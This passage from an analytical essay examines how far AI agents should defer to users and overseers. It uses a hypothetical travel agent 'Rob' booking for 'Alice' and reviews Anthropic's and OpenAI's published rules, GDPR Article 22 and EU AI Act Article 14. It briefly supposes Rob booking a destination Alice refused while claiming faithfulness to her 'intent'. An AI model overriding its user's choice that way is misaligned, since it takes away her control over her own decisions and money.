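More recently, Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that programmers using Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, and gave this as a reason to let a classifier approve routine actions. The figure doesn't show how many of them had read the requests. They may have approved so many because few were objectionable. But they still refused 7% of requests, which is a lot of refusals to lose unless the classifier blocks the same actions.

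Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users oversee the agent differently rather than less. New users let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and people with long experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. So people seem to stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That makes sense for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version. But interrupting Rob after it has paid for something won't get Alice's money back, so I wouldn't take these figures as a reason for Rob to stop asking her before a purchase.

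If routine questions make people careless, Rob should ask fewer of them and make each one easier to judge. "Approve booking?" is easy to say yes to without thinking, so Rob could tell her what she would be agreeing to: "This ticket to Porto can't be refunded, and you would miss Ben's concert." Rob could also ask her to pick between two hotels, which she can't do by pressing the same button every time.

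### Rules that developers set for their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to help users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude may voice its concerns but should then fix the bug the programmer's way. This forbids what this report calls reinterpretation.

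But Anthropic also distinguishes helpfulness from naive instruction-following and wants it to reflect care for users' "deep interests and intentions". That is closer to what Enoch calls non-alienation. The company judges reliance by whether people would, on reflection, endorse it, a test that again relies on the idea of an ideal adviser. These aims usually agree. When Alice's deep interests conflict with her instructions, the model has to judge how to weigh them, and Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules.

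The document asks Claude to defer most firmly to people with the proper authority to oversee AI, rather than to users like Alice. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine these people, for example when they tell it to stop, even if it is confident in its reasoning. Unlike the machine in the off-switch game, Claude isn't supposed to defer less as it becomes surer. The stated reason is still instrumental, because training is imperfect and a model may have flawed values without knowing it. Anthropic adds that supporting oversight doesn't mean doing whatever individual users say. Whether Claude respects Alice's "no" to a hotel therefore depends mainly on its helpfulness and ethics, rather than on this rule.

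OpenAI started with a model more like a tool. In the April 2025 version of its public rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. By October 2025, it told models to obey users and developers unless an instruction fell into specific categories that called for refusal or a safer answer. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an OpenAI post on an earlier revision, adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them, which rules out some kinds of shaping.

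The current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement, this version organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also adds guidance on memory, personalisation and oversight, and revises the guidance on side effects, all areas where an assistant acts on inferred preferences. Human agency is now a separate value, but "intent" can be read as loosely as Anthropic's "deep interests". Rob could book Madeira and claim to be faithful to Alice's intent, unless respect for her agency prevents the booking.

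Both companies also rank the parties that give a model instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that determines which instruction applies when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree. Under the same framework, an agent given vague instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling what it does in the real world. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between itself, the businesses that build on its models, and users. If a travel company builds Rob on either company's model, the travel company can give Rob instructions as well as Alice.

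Someone who cares about results will think these rules are good as far as the models follow them, though Anthropic admits that Claude may not always do so. A republican will object that the companies can change them. Anthropic expects to revise its document in important ways, and OpenAI revised its rules on 29 October, about ten weeks after the 18 August update listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Alice has no vote on these changes. But because the rules are published, she and others can try to hold the companies to them, while Nora had nothing similar to hold Torvald to.

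### What European law gives her

European law offers some protection that doesn't depend on a developer's promises, though it fits Alice's case badly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

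When a company relies on the exception for contracts or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give the person at least the right to have a human on its side intervene, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. A ticket binds Alice to a contract, so a lawyer might argue that it has legal effects, but an ordinary hotel booking is very different from what the drafters had in mind.

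Even where Article 22(3) applies, she can make a human at the company review the decision but can't veto it. The reviewer can hear her out and change nothing. If she still objects, she can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. This is fairly close to Pettit's idea of contesting a decision, which includes the possibility of losing. It is also slow, and her trip to Porto would be over before anyone ruled on it.

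Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used to sort job applications or assess whether people can have a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

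These powers belong to the overseer, not to the person the decision is about. If a bank's software turns down Alice's loan, someone at the bank must be able to overrule it, but Article 14 doesn't give Alice that power. Booking holidays isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

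EU shoppers can generally cancel an online purchase within fourteen days without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for fixed dates. If Rob books Alice a bad hotel, she can get her money back only if the hotel agrees or he chose a rate with free cancellation.
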